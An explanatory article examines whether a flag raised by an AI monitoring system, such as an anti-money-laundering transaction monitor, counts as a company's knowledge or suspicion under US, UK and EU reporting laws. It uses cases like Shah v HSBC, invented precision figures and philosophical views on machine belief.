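# When an AI System's Flag Counts as the Company's Knowledge or Suspicion, and Who Must Then Report

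## What an AI flag is, and what it means for a company to know something

Many companies run software that reads their own payments, messages and records for signs of wrongdoing. An AI monitor is an AI system that does this work, and a flag is the mark it puts on an item as possible wrongdoing, usually with a score or a written reason. Many laws require a company to report wrongdoing to the authorities once the company "knows" or "suspects" that it has occurred. Legislators were thinking of human minds when they chose those words. Whether a flag can count as knowledge or suspicion, and who must then report, depends partly on what a flag is and partly on what it means for a company, which has no mind, to know something. Banks offer the clearest examples because governments have long required them to watch customers' accounts and report what looks like money laundering.

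### From a payment to a flag

A bank's monitoring system takes in the details of each payment (amount, time, sender, recipient and country) and the bank's information about the customer, such as occupation, usual activity and earlier alerts. Older systems then apply fixed rules. *Automated Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring Systems (2007)* (2018), guidance from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, describes rules-based monitoring as comparing activity with pre-set thresholds or patterns. It describes profiling as using statistics to compare a customer's activity with their own past or with a peer group.

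Rules are easy to understand but also easy to evade. The FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, gives the example of a filter that flags only cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. People who launder cash know the threshold and deposit slightly less. The bank can add a rule for, say, repeated $3,000 deposits that total $30,000 within 15 days, but each rule still flags only a pattern that somebody anticipated.

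Developers usually train a machine-learning monitor on past cases that investigators have already resolved. The monitor learns which combinations of details were associated with the cases they judged suspicious. It then gives each new payment a score, which is in effect an estimate of how likely an investigator would be to find that payment suspicious. The score therefore reflects earlier investigators' habits, including bad ones. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, says in its 2025 paper *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* that some past reports may have been "defensive in nature", filed without much confidence that a crime lay behind them.

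Someone has to set a threshold before the monitor's scores have any effect. Payments that score above it are flagged, and the rest go through without anyone looking at them. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of truly suspicious payments that the monitor catches. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, so whoever sets it decides how many innocent customers the bank will examine for each guilty one, and how many guilty ones it will miss.

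*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) shows one way people make that choice. About one transaction in 1,000 is laundering, and each alert takes an analyst about an hour. The researchers use one stretch of data to pick the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of alerts are right, then measure how much of the laundering the model still finds on a separate stretch. They also measure performance when analysts work down a ranked list as far as their hours allow. Then, whether anyone reads about a given payment depends on how busy the month is.

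Rarity drags precision down harder than most people expect. In *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026), one model caught 60% of the suspicious accounts in a synthetic dataset and wrongly flagged 15% of the innocent ones. Since 20% of the accounts were suspicious, half of its alerts were right. The researchers warn that real data hold far fewer suspicious accounts. With the same two rates and the Rwandan figure of one in 1,000, the sum comes out like this:

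precision = (0.001 × 0.60) / (0.001 × 0.60 + 0.999 × 0.15) ≈ 0.004

About one alert in 250 is correct. The model's error rates are unchanged, but there are far more innocent accounts that it can flag by mistake.

Published precision figures vary widely. The same quantum-computing paper cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts from rule-based systems are false. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), a system for finding money mules (people who pass on criminal money through their own accounts) ran live for a month with three full-time analysts and had a precision of 89% on 302 monthly alerts. The older rules at the same institution had a precision of 61% on 211 alerts. One month at one institution is weak evidence about monitors in general, but the figures vary enough that a court or compliance officer can conclude very little from an AI flag without knowing the system's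 precision. Even a high figure needs checking, because a firm can set its system to raise fewer alerts just to improve the statistics, a practice the FCA warns against.

### When the flag comes with reasons

An alert from a fixed rule reports one fact, such as a cash deposit above a limit. It is correct as long as the data are correct, and the analyst can see immediately what triggered it. A machine-learning alert is based on a combination of factors that may be hard to identify. The Wolfsberg Group suggests using large language models to write summaries that explain the risk to the investigator and propose next steps.

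*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes such a system for anti-money-laundering (AML) work. The language model receives the original alert, surrounding transactions, the customer's profile, the bank's policies and, where available, similar earlier cases. It returns a recommendation to dismiss, monitor or escalate, with a confidence level, a written rationale that cites its evidence, and suggested next steps. The rationale might be one that an experienced investigator could have written, as in this invented example: "Nine cash deposits just under the limit, at five branches, with no link to the customer's stated business."

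Reasons of this kind can go wrong in ways that a rule's alert cannot. The model may invent an amount or a policy, or give reasons that had little to do with its recommendation. Torres and colleagues test for the second problem by removing a piece of evidence and checking whether the recommendation and rationale change to match. On synthetic data, their full system scored 0.98 for citation validity and 0.76 on this faithfulness test. A citation in a written finding is therefore better evidence that the cited record exists than that the record led to the conclusion. A fluent paragraph looks much more like somebody's belief than a score of 0.83 does, even though fluency doesn't measure precision.

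Banks are already buying this technology. In May 2026 the financial technology company FIS announced an AI agent, developed with Anthropic, that gathers evidence from a bank's systems, compares activity with known laundering patterns and sends the highest-risk cases to an investigator (FIS, 2026). By October FIS had opened it to all US banks (FinTech Global, *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar*, 2026). FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its own AI agents halve the time it takes to research an alert (Crosman, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, 2026).

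After a system raises a flag, staff review it to decide whether it is well founded. US examiners expect them to compare the alert with the account and customer records, then pass their findings to a person or committee with authority to decide whether to file a report. The bank should document the reason for the decision either way. Staff dismiss many flags at this stage. A system may flag an innocent deposit because it is far out of line with the customer's past activity, and the FFIEC gives the examples of a customer who sells a house or inherits money.

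### How a company can know something

A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts, sue and commit offences, but it has no mind. When a statute's application depends on what a company knew, a court needs a rule that identifies one or more people and treats what they did or thought as the company's own. Lawyers call this attribution.

Attributing an employee's act to the company seldom causes trouble. If a purchasing manager signs an order within the limits of the job, the company has bought the goods. Attributing a state of mind is harder, because the people in a company know different things. Warehouse staff may know that a shipment never arrived while accounts staff pay for it in good faith.

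English courts long relied on Viscount Haldane's phrase, the company's "directing mind and will". It came from a case in which a ship ran aground after its badly maintained engines failed, and the judges had to decide whether the owning company was itself at fault for the loss of the cargo. In a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), the speaker credits Lord Hoffmann with ending the phrase's special status eighty years later, in the Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). New Zealand law required an investment company to give notice once it held a substantial stake in another company, and the judges held that the company knew of a stake its own investment managers had bought.

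Whose knowledge counts as the company's depends on the country and the statute, and some US courts have even added together what separate employees knew. But all of these rules start from what people know. Software is neither an employee nor a director, so it is not obvious how the rules apply to a flag that no person has read.

### Reporting duties, and the ladder from suspicion to knowledge

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority about something without being asked. Each duty has a trigger, the condition that creates it. The FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025) describes two main reports that US banks must file under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and their triggers are quite different. A bank must file a currency transaction report when a transaction involves more than $10,000 in cash, a test that a computer can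 apply as well as a person can. The trigger for a suspicious activity report (SAR) depends largely on a state of mind, because a bank must file one on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the transaction may involve money laundering or other illegal activity.

Those words name the usual rungs of a ladder. Suppose a clerk pays the invoices of a supplier.

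- The clerk has a suspicion on thinking there is a real possibility that the supplier is a sham. The clerk need not think it probable.
- There are reasonable grounds for suspicion if the facts available would lead a sensible person in that job to suspect. Perhaps the supplier's address is a vacant plot and its bank account is in a colleague's name.
- The clerk has knowledge on being sure that the supplier is a sham, with good reason, and being right. The colleague may have confessed.

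Suspicion, reasonable grounds and knowledge do not quite form a single scale, because suspicion and knowledge are states of mind, whereas reasonable grounds depend on the evidence. A clerk can have strong evidence in the file and suspect nothing, or become suspicious on very little evidence. The difference matters a good deal for AI monitors because an unread flag is plainly in the company's files, but it is unclear whether anyone knows or suspects anything as a result.

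None of these standards requires proof of a crime that would satisfy a court. US banks do not have to confirm the underlying offence, and the FFIEC leaves that task to law enforcement.

### The cost of a mistake in either direction

A company that has a suspicion and does not report it may face prosecution. But treating every flag as a suspicion and acting on it is also dangerous, as the English litigation between Jayesh Shah and HSBC's private bank shows.

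In September 2006 Shah, a businessman with interests in Zimbabwe, told HSBC to send about $28.8 million back to an account elsewhere. The bank declined, reported a suspicion to the authorities, and made the transfer only on 3 October, after they consented. It delayed other payments in the same way. Shah sued, alleging among other things that the Zimbabwean authorities had seized some of his assets as a result. He put the loss at about $331 million.

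A bank that ignores its customer's instructions normally breaks its contract. In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), HSBC's defence was that it suspected money laundering, so carrying out Shah's instructions without official consent would have been a crime. A High Court judge dismissed Shah's claim without a trial, relying on a solicitor's statement that at least three unnamed employees had been suspicious of each transaction. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on the question of suspicion, holding that the bank had to prove it and that Shah could insist on a trial at which it did so. Lord Justice Longmore acknowledged that Parliament had put banks "in a most unenviable position", since they risk prosecution if they say nothing and litigation from angry customers if they hold up a payment.

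HSBC eventually won. The Law Gazette reported that the suspicion had been honestly and genuinely held by the bank's nominated officer, the person a UK firm appoints to receive internal suspicions and decide whether to report them. A bank that had stopped the money because of a flag nobody had read could not have identified anyone who held such a suspicion.

American banks have broader protection when they report. Federal law shields a bank and its staff from civil liability for disclosing any possible violation to the authorities, including one below the reporting thresholds, and for not telling the customer about the disclosure. The wording the FFIEC quotes does not mention refusing a payment. The immunity also does not help a bank that released the money without reporting anything. In *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* (2026), the lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau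 expect stored alerts and review decisions to shape disputes over what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment.

### An invented case

In this invented example, a bank's AI monitor scans 1,000,000 payments a month, of which 200 are reportable. The monitor raises 2,000 flags, and 160 of them are correct. Each flag here counts as one payment, although a real flag may cover several.

| | Truly reportable | Not reportable | Total |
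|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 1,840 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 997,960 | 998,000 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor finds 160 of the 200 reportable payments, a recall of 80%. Its precision is 8%, so any one flag has a 92% chance of being wrong before review. A flag is still informative, because a flagged payment is 400 times as likely to be reportable as one picked at random (1 in 12.5 versus 1 in 5,000). The bank would report 1,840 payments without cause if it reported every flag unread, and would fail to report 160 reportable ones if it ignored them all.

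One of the 2,000 flags concerns payments that the bank's chief financial officer approved. Like the others, it has a score and a short written reason. When it reaches the queue, nobody has opened it or can say yet whether it belongs with the 160 or the 1,840. The chief financial officer may already know, however, and is among the people whose knowledge a court would most readily treat as the bank's own.

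## First question: what state of mind the reporting law requires

Whether the bank must report the chief financial officer's payments depends first on the wording of the reporting law. Some duties arise when an event occurs, regardless of what anyone thinks about it. Others depend on what somebody actually knows or suspects, on whether the evidence would make a reasonable person suspect, or on whether information has reached the company. A single statute often joins several of these triggers with "or", so it is safer to classify each phrase separately than to classify the statute as a whole.

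### Events that trigger a report whatever anyone thinks

The US currency transaction report has a trigger of this kind, which FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001) quotes as "a transaction in currency of more than $10,000". FinCEN is the Treasury bureau that collects these reports. If a customer deposits $12,000 in cash from selling a car, the bank has to file even if the teller saw the sale. The threshold may change. Roland (2026) reported in July, in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, that members of Congress wanted FinCEN to raise it.

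A flag doesn't affect this duty. The bank must report the $12,000 even if the laundering score is near zero, and it doesn't have to file a currency report on a single $9,000 deposit even if the score is high. Software matters only for detecting that the event has happened.

Knowledge does matter when a customer splits cash across several transactions. Under eCFR's *Aggregation*, the current federal rule, a bank treats several cash transactions in one day as a single transaction if it "has knowledge" that they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003) describes a customer who gave $7,000 to each of two agents of a money transmitter on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the transmitter knew about both, so it had to file a report.

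FinCEN's *How should a financial institution complete a CTR* (1992) defines "knowledge" to include both what a partner, director, officer or employee knows and knowledge on the part of "any existing automated or manual system" that allows the institution to add up transactions. A bank therefore counts as knowing the total once its system has it, even if no employee has looked. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* makes management responsible for ensuring that systems or practices add up cash transactions across the whole bank. Without that responsibility, the word "existing" might reward a bank for having no such system.

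### What somebody actually knows or suspects

Section 332 of the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 sets a purely subjective test for nominated officers outside the regulated sector, which covers banking, accountancy and other businesses with special anti-laundering duties. An officer who receives an internal disclosure must report if the officer "knows or suspects" that another person is engaged in money laundering.

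One of the main laundering offences requires the same state of mind. The UK government's *Guidance on money laundering reporting obligations* (2024) summarises section 328 as covering a person who becomes concerned in an arrangement "knowing or suspecting" that it helps someone to acquire, keep, use or control criminal property. A firm can avoid the offence by reporting first and getting consent to proceed, as HSBC did with Jayesh Shah's transfers.

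Knowledge and suspicion refer to what a person actually thought, so an officer who honestly sees nothing wrong in a damning file has neither, although a jury might not believe the officer. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the English Court of Appeal described suspicion as thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist.

On the ordinary meaning of the words, a flag satisfies this kind of trigger only if it makes a person suspicious. An analyst who reads the flag may become suspicious, or may see that the customer has just sold a house and suspect nothing. If nobody has opened the flag, a prosecutor would have to argue that the monitor's output was itself a suspicion.

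### What the evidence would make a reasonable person suspect

The US trigger for suspicious activity reports goes beyond actual suspicion, because eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* adds the words "has reason to suspect". Section 330 of the UK Act, which applies inside the regulated sector, similarly covers a person who "knows or suspects" that someone is laundering money or "has reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting" it.

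These extra words make it easier for a flag to trigger the duty to report, because a flag can be evidence even if nobody has formed a belief, though the evidence still has to be strong enough.

FinCEN and four other US agencies said in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that transactions at or near $10,000 do not on their own require a suspicious activity report. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the currency report. A fixed rule that flags every deposit between $9,000 and $10,000 will therefore produce many flags that do not meet this requirement, although banks may still use such monitoring to find cases worth examining.

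The FFIEC similarly says that a bank that receives a grand jury subpoena about a customer should review the customer's account, but that the subpoena does not by itself require a report. A subpoena is much more alarming than a flag, though the comparison isn't perfect, since law enforcement already knows about the customer it is investigating. Even so, it is hard to see why a bare score from a monitor that is wrong 92% of the time should require more than a review.

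A flag with a written reason may have a different legal effect from a flag with the same score and no reason. Suppose the flag on the chief financial officer's payments records that the supplier's address is a vacant plot and that its bank account is in the officer's name. If accurate, those facts would be grounds for suspicion wherever the bank kept them, and the monitor has only brought them together. If a flag gives a score of 0.83 and no facts, its weight as evidence depends entirely on the monitor's precision at that score.

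One part of the US rule covers transactions that are out of character for the customer, which is what statistical profiling detects. But it applies only if the bank also knows "of no reasonable explanation for the transaction after examining the available facts". A flag can show that a payment is unusual, but not that anyone has looked for an explanation and failed to find one. The rule doesn't specify who must examine the facts, so a bank might argue that an AI agent can do it, though the FFIEC's manual gives the job to "assigned personnel".

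The parts of the rule on criminal proceeds and on evading reporting requirements do not mention an examination. Under those parts, a flag alone could in principle give a bank reason to suspect, if the facts in it were strong enough.

The UK wording makes this harder because section 330 requires that the information giving a person reasonable grounds came "to him in the course of a business in the regulated sector". An unread flag has not obviously come to anyone. In UK legislation "him" can include a company, so a prosecutor could argue that the firm itself received the flag. Other parts of the section suggest that Parliament had human employees in mind. For example, a person who neither knew nor suspected has a defence if their employer failed to provide the required training, which makes little sense for software.

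How the information arrived can also matter. The government's guidance describes a newer defence for people who learned of the matter only through an immigration or status check under the Immigration Act 2014. The safest reading of section 330 is that a flag counts through a person who receives it. That person may then have reasonable grounds for suspicion even if they have not drawn the obvious conclusion.

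### Information that has reached the company

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to report immediately if it "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product breaches a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The section does not mention suspicion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2018) contains both the statutory wording and the regulator's interpretation of it.

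A company can have a duty to report even if it does not believe that its product is defective, and it can deny the defect in the report. By contrast, the exemption in section 15(b) applies only if the company has "actual knowledge" that the regulator already has adequate information. Congress used a mental-state word for the exemption but not for the duty, which is a good reason to think that the difference was deliberate.

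The test used by the regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, nevertheless depends on a person. It treats a company as having obtained information when that information is received by an official or employee who is reasonably likely to be "capable of appreciating the significance of the information". Suppose a heater manufacturer has an AI monitor that reads customer emails and groups together fourteen complaints about melted plugs. The monitor isn't an employee, so what matters is who receives its flag. A product engineer would probably understand the flag's importance, but a temporary worker who closes support tickets might not. The rule requires the employee to have received the information and does not mention reading it, so a flag in the engineer's inbox may count before the engineer opens it.

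The company won't necessarily be protected if it sends the flag to nobody. The Commission also treats a company as knowing what a reasonable person in its circumstances would know, including anything it would have learned by taking due care to check complaints. This is called constructive knowledge. A manufacturer that installed a monitor to read complaints and then ignored its output would struggle to argue that due care would not have revealed the melted plugs.

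The regulations also set time limits, which leave out weekends and holidays:

- Information should ordinarily take no more than 5 days to get from the employee to the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting.
- If the information is not clearly reportable, the company may investigate for up to 10 days, or longer if it can show that the extra time is reasonable. After 10 days the Commission assumes that the company has everything a diligent investigation would have found.
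- The company should report within 24 hours of having information that reasonably supports the conclusion.

If the engineer received the heater flag on Monday 2 March 2026 and each stage took the full time in turn, the deadline would be Tuesday 24 March. That is the latest possible deadline for an ambiguous flag. If the emails already made the danger clear, the company would not have the 10 days. CPSC staff advise companies, "when in doubt, report". These regulations are the CPSC's interpretation of the statute, so a court could still read "obtains information" differently.

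The breach rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, similarly combines actual and constructive knowledge. A hospital or health insurer must notify patients of certain breaches of their medical information. It is treated as discovering a breach on the first day it knows of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. It is also treated as knowing what any workforce member or agent knows or should have known, except the person who committed the breach.

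Suppose a monitor flags a nurse for opening a celebrity's medical records without a reason. The nurse's knowledge doesn't count as the hospital's, but the privacy officer's does once the officer reads the flag and understands what happened. The monitor is not part of the workforce, because the workforce consists of employees, volunteers, trainees and other persons under the hospital's direct control. Even an unread flag matters, because a regulator can argue that reasonable diligence would have included reading it. An outside company that runs the monitor might be the hospital's agent, in which case its employees' knowledge could also count.

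EU law more often treats the organisation itself as aware, without naming a person who must receive the information. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller must notify the regulator of a breach, where feasible no later than 72 hours "after having become aware" of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

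The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022* that a controller is aware of a breach when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. In one of the Board's examples, a controller detects a possible intrusion, checks its systems and confirms that the intruder has compromised data, by which point it is certainly aware. An intrusion alert with a precision of 8% falls far short of reasonable certainty, but a system that automatically confirms that a customer database has left the network might provide it. Article 33 does not expressly require an employee to read that confirmation, but the Board expects companies to pass detected breaches up to the right level of management, so in practice it envisages people being involved.

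Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store material that users post. A provider must promptly tell the authorities if it "becomes aware of any information giving rise to a suspicion" of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A message that an AI monitor has flagged as a threat could be such information. But the provider must inform the authorities of "its suspicion", which suggests that someone there has formed one. It is therefore unclear whether a flag alone is enough, and a report is much easier to justify after a person has read the message.

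Article 73 of the EU AI Act uses several kinds of trigger for reporting serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, that involve high-risk AI systems. The provider must report once it has established that the system caused the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. For a death, the provider must report as soon as it "suspects" a causal relationship, and within 10 days at most. A monitor that analyses the system's logs could supply good evidence of a likely link, but it is less clear that the provider has "established" anything until somebody accepts the analysis.

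The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 73 would apply. The European Commission published draft guidance on the article in September 2025, then in November proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Because Article 73 covers only systems that are legally high-risk, a provider needs to check the timetable for its own type of system.

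| Trigger | Law | Operative words | Can a flag alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | US currency report, single transaction | "more than $10,000" | Irrelevant |
| Actual state of mind | US currency report, several transactions | "has knowledge" | Yes, for a bank system's total |
| Actual state of mind | UK Proceeds of Crime Act, s 332 | "knows or suspects" | Only through a person |
| Objective grounds | US suspicious activity report | "has reason to suspect" | Possibly, if its facts are strong |
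| Objective grounds | UK Proceeds of Crime Act, s 330 | "reasonable grounds" | Probably only through a person |
| Information | US product safety, s 15(b) | "obtains information" | Through a capable employee, or as evidence of what due care would reveal |
| Information | HIPAA breach rule | "workforce member or agent" | Through a person, or as evidence of what diligence would reveal |
| Awareness | GDPR, Art 33 | "become aware" | Possibly, if it gives reasonable certainty |
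| Awareness | Digital Services Act, Art 18 | "becomes aware of any information" | Unclear |
| Mixed | EU AI Act, Art 73 | "reasonable likelihood", "suspects" | Evidence of a likely link; suspicion needs a person |

### Why the recipient matters as much as the mental state

"Suspects" requires a thought, so a flag has to be a thought or cause one. "Reason to suspect" requires only evidence, and a company can test the quality of its monitor's evidence by measuring the monitor's precision. "Obtains information" requires even less, because a company can receive information without anyone drawing a conclusion from it. On the wording alone, a machine's output should satisfy objective and information-based triggers more easily than subjective ones.

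The rules that name a human recipient complicate that argument. If information only had to arrive, the heater manufacturer would have obtained the complaints as soon as the emails reached its server, but the Commission looks for an employee who can understand them. Section 330 sets an objective test but also requires that the information "came to him". Both rules drop the need for a human belief but still require a human recipient, or at least someone who can receive information.

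FinCEN's rule on adding up cash transactions requires "knowledge", which seems the hardest standard for a machine to meet, but FinCEN expressly counts information in a bank's automated system. The equivalent rule for casinos, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), treats a casino as knowing about the transactions if an owner, officer, director or employee knows about them while doing their job, including from examining "machine-readable media". An unread total in a casino's computer is therefore not enough, whereas FinCEN's ruling would count the same total in a bank's system.

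The bank ruling should not be extended to every AI monitor. FinCEN was defining knowledge for the purpose of adding up cash. Once the system has matched two $7,000 deposits to a customer, no further judgement is needed to total them at $14,000. A laundering score, however, does not settle whether the payment is suspicious.

Even where a law requires a person to receive the information, that person may have to do very little. Suppose the heater manufacturer's engineer opens the flag, decides that fourteen customers must all have misused their plugs, and closes it. If the law required actual suspicion, the flag would not trigger a duty to report, because the engineer honestly disbelieved it. Under the product-safety rule, however, the company has already received the information, and the Commission can decide whether that information reasonably supported concluding that the heater was dangerous.

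For the unread flag on the chief financial officer's payments, the most important words in the US rule are therefore "has reason to suspect". A regulator could rely on strong facts in the flag without proving that anyone had opened it. The FFIEC also lists crimes involving abuse by bank insiders as reportable in any amount, so small payments could still be reportable. A UK prosecutor using section 330 would first have to show whom the information came to.

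## Whether a machine's output can itself be a suspicion

If nobody reads the flag on the chief financial officer's payments, a UK prosecutor relying on the words "knows or suspects" has to argue that the flag was itself a suspicion. English judges considered that idea in *Shah v HSBC*, where the bank's customer, Jayesh Shah, argued the opposite. He wanted to show that the bank had suspected nothing, because without a suspicion it had no excuse for delaying his transfers. One of his arguments was that a suspicion generated automatically by a computer program is not held by any human being and so falls outside the Proceeds of Crime Act.

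### Mechanical suspicion in Shah v HSBC

Mr Justice Hamblen dealt with the argument in one short paragraph of his 2009 High Court judgment. He wrote that Shah's contention "may well be correct" if no human held the suspicion. But he said this was not such a case and doubted that one would realistically arise, because human decisions would be "an inevitable part of the disclosure process".

HSBC staff reported suspicions to the compliance department, which passed them to the nominated officer. The employees who had suspicions, as mentioned by HSBC's solicitor, worked at three different stages of this process.

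A year later the Court of Appeal was slightly more guarded. Lord Justice Longmore rejected Shah's other challenges to HSBC's suspicion outright, but said the position on a mechanically generated suspicion "may be less clear in theory". He found it "almost impossible to suppose" that a report to the authorities would have no human input, and the evidence of three human reviewers settled the point on the facts anyway. The court excluded the issue of mechanical suspicion from the trial, which HSBC won in 2012.

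Neither judge had to decide what would happen if a computer had produced the only suspicion, so neither remark binds a later court. Hamblen leaned towards Shah's view and Longmore left the matter open. Both relied mainly on a prediction that the problem would not come up.

If only a human can suspect, a bank whose software freezes a payment overnight cannot use HSBC's defence until somebody looks at the flag. But the same rule protects a bank that lets a flagged payment through before anyone has read the flag. Under section 340(3) of the Act, property is "criminal property" only if the alleged offender knows or suspects that it comes from crime, so a bank that suspects nothing does not commit the main laundering offences. A court that adopted a human-only rule out of sympathy for a customer like Shah would therefore also help banks that don't review their flags, at least where the law does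 not add a "reasonable grounds" test.

### What a person has to think

The judges in *Shah* took their definition of suspicion from *R v Da Silva*, under which the defendant "must think" money laundering is a more than fanciful possibility. Vague unease is not enough, but the suspicion doesn't have to be clear or rest on reasonable grounds.

In *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank Plc & Ors* (2006), the Court of Appeal applied the same definition to a civil dispute. A customer had agreed to buy mobile phones for £200,000 plus VAT and sell them to a Swiss company for £215,200, expecting to reclaim the tax. NatWest refused to pay for the phones, and its solicitors wrote that the bank had made a disclosure to Customs. The customer wanted to know who at the bank was suspicious, and complained that the only grounds seemed to be the involvement of mobile phones and an offshore account.

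The judges held that the quality of the grounds for a suspicion was irrelevant, because its existence is "a subjective fact". Longmore said, "The relevant bank employee either suspects or he does not." The court added that, in an appropriate case, the suspicion must be "of a settled nature". A leading textbook had suggested that any fleeting thought was enough, but even its co-author, appearing for the authorities, told the court he was uneasy about that definition.

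The test therefore requires very little evidence, but somebody must actually have the thought. This suits a cashier with a hunch and no proof but fits an AI monitor poorly, because the monitor may have assembled excellent evidence that no employee has thought about. In *Shah*, Hamblen considered a clerical error in which a bank employee suspects customer A but the bank reports customer B. He observed that nobody might ever have had a genuine suspicion about B. If so, a report in the right form does not prove that anyone suspected the customer it names.

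The wording of these judgments is weaker evidence than it first appears that a machine's output cannot be a suspicion. The judges wrote "think" and "employee" because their cases were about what employees thought. They were deciding how much evidence a suspicion needs, and nobody had asked them who or what can have one.

### Whether an 8% chance is more than fanciful

In the invented bank, 160 of the month's 2,000 flags are right, so a flagged payment has an 8% chance of being reportable, or about 1 in 12. Neither *Da Silva* nor *K Ltd* puts a percentage on "fanciful", but it would be an odd description of a 1 in 12 chance. The 1 in 5,000 chance for a payment picked at random seems much closer to what the judges meant.

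Suppose the analyst opens a flag, knows the monitor's precision, and thinks there is a 1 in 12 chance of money laundering. She seems to meet the *Da Silva* test before looking at anything else. If so, the bank would have to report all 2,000 payments just because she opened the queue, and 1,840 of those reports would be without cause.

The requirement of a settled suspicion offers one solution, because an analyst who is about to check the customer's file can hardly have a settled suspicion yet. The check also changes the odds that a flag is right. Suppose it finds an innocent explanation, such as a house sale, for 60% of the wrong flags and 2% of the right ones.

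| After the check | Reportable | Not reportable | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent explanation found | 3 | 1,104 | 0.3% |
| No explanation found | 157 | 736 | 18% |

The analyst can now close 1,107 flags on which any remaining possibility is close to fanciful. Each of the other 893 has an 18% chance of being right, and she would find it difficult to say that she had considered one and suspected nothing. On this view, the 8% figure is a reason to review a flag promptly, and any suspicion arises at the end of the review.

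If no analyst opens the flag, it is hard to say who thinks there is an 8% chance that it is right. That figure isn't in the flag; somebody at the bank calculated it later by counting how many flags proved right. The compliance manager who reads it knows that around 160 of the flagged payments are probably reportable, but isn't thinking about any particular customer. Like the bank in Hamblen's example, the manager has a real suspicion, but not about the person named in the report.

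The remaining candidate is the monitor, which did at least process the payment in question. But if its internal state is a kind of thinking, the thought would be in the score, and the flag only records that the score passed a threshold. Payments just below the threshold might have a 3% chance of being reportable, which is arguably also more than fanciful. The bank would then suspect thousands of customers whom its monitor never flagged, and moving the threshold would not change that. Anyone who wants to treat flags as suspicions needs to explain why suspicion should begin at the threshold, which often depends on how many analysts the bank employs.

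### Whether a machine can believe anything

A suspicion is a weak sort of belief, so the question resembles the philosophical question of whether an AI system can have beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) says that belief is most commonly understood as a mental state that expresses an attitude towards the truth of some proposition. Philosophers disagree about what that involves. Representationalists look for something inside the believer that represents the proposition, while dispositionalists look at how the believer tends to behave. The paper describes ascribing beliefs to AI systems as controversial and notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted.

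People who think that only a mind can believe argue that a monitor's output cannot be a suspicion. A thermometer responds reliably to heat, and its reading may cause somebody to open a window, but it has no beliefs about the temperature. On this view, a monitor's score is just a more complicated reading, and calling it a suspicion is a figure of speech that can be useful but should not be relied on in a criminal trial.

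The rival view is that belief is a role, and anything that fills the role has the belief. The philosophers Goldstein and Lederman state a version called interpretationism, which holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether language models behave that predictably. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked a model 16 separate questions about each case. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds. The researchers inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the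 answers and used it to predict the rest.

For the best models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The weaker models were much less consistent and often changed their decisions when the researchers reworded the same choice as a bet. Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other answers.

Suppose the bank's monitor is a capable language model that investigates the chief financial officer's supplier. It estimates a 40% chance that the supplier is a sham, recommends escalation, and advises against paying the next invoice. If one underlying estimate explains all three outputs, an interpretationist would say the model has a degree of belief that the supplier is a sham, and a 40% chance is well above fanciful.

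Some theories that require an inner representation may also allow that such a system has beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which store their memories and plans as ordinary sentences. These sentences have meaning and directly affect what the agent does next, which is enough for some representationalists to count them as beliefs. The paper accepts that psychofunctionalists might disagree, because they define belief by its role in human psychology, and language agents are built very differently from humans.

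A simple monitor easily passes a test of predictability, though. If it flags everything it scores above 0.8, the score predicts its behaviour perfectly, but the amount of smoke predicts a smoke alarm's behaviour almost as well. Smolin and Wilder's result is interesting because one number predicted many different kinds of decision. The case for attributing beliefs is much weaker for a scoring system that makes only one kind of decision than for an AI agent that gathers evidence and recommends what to do.

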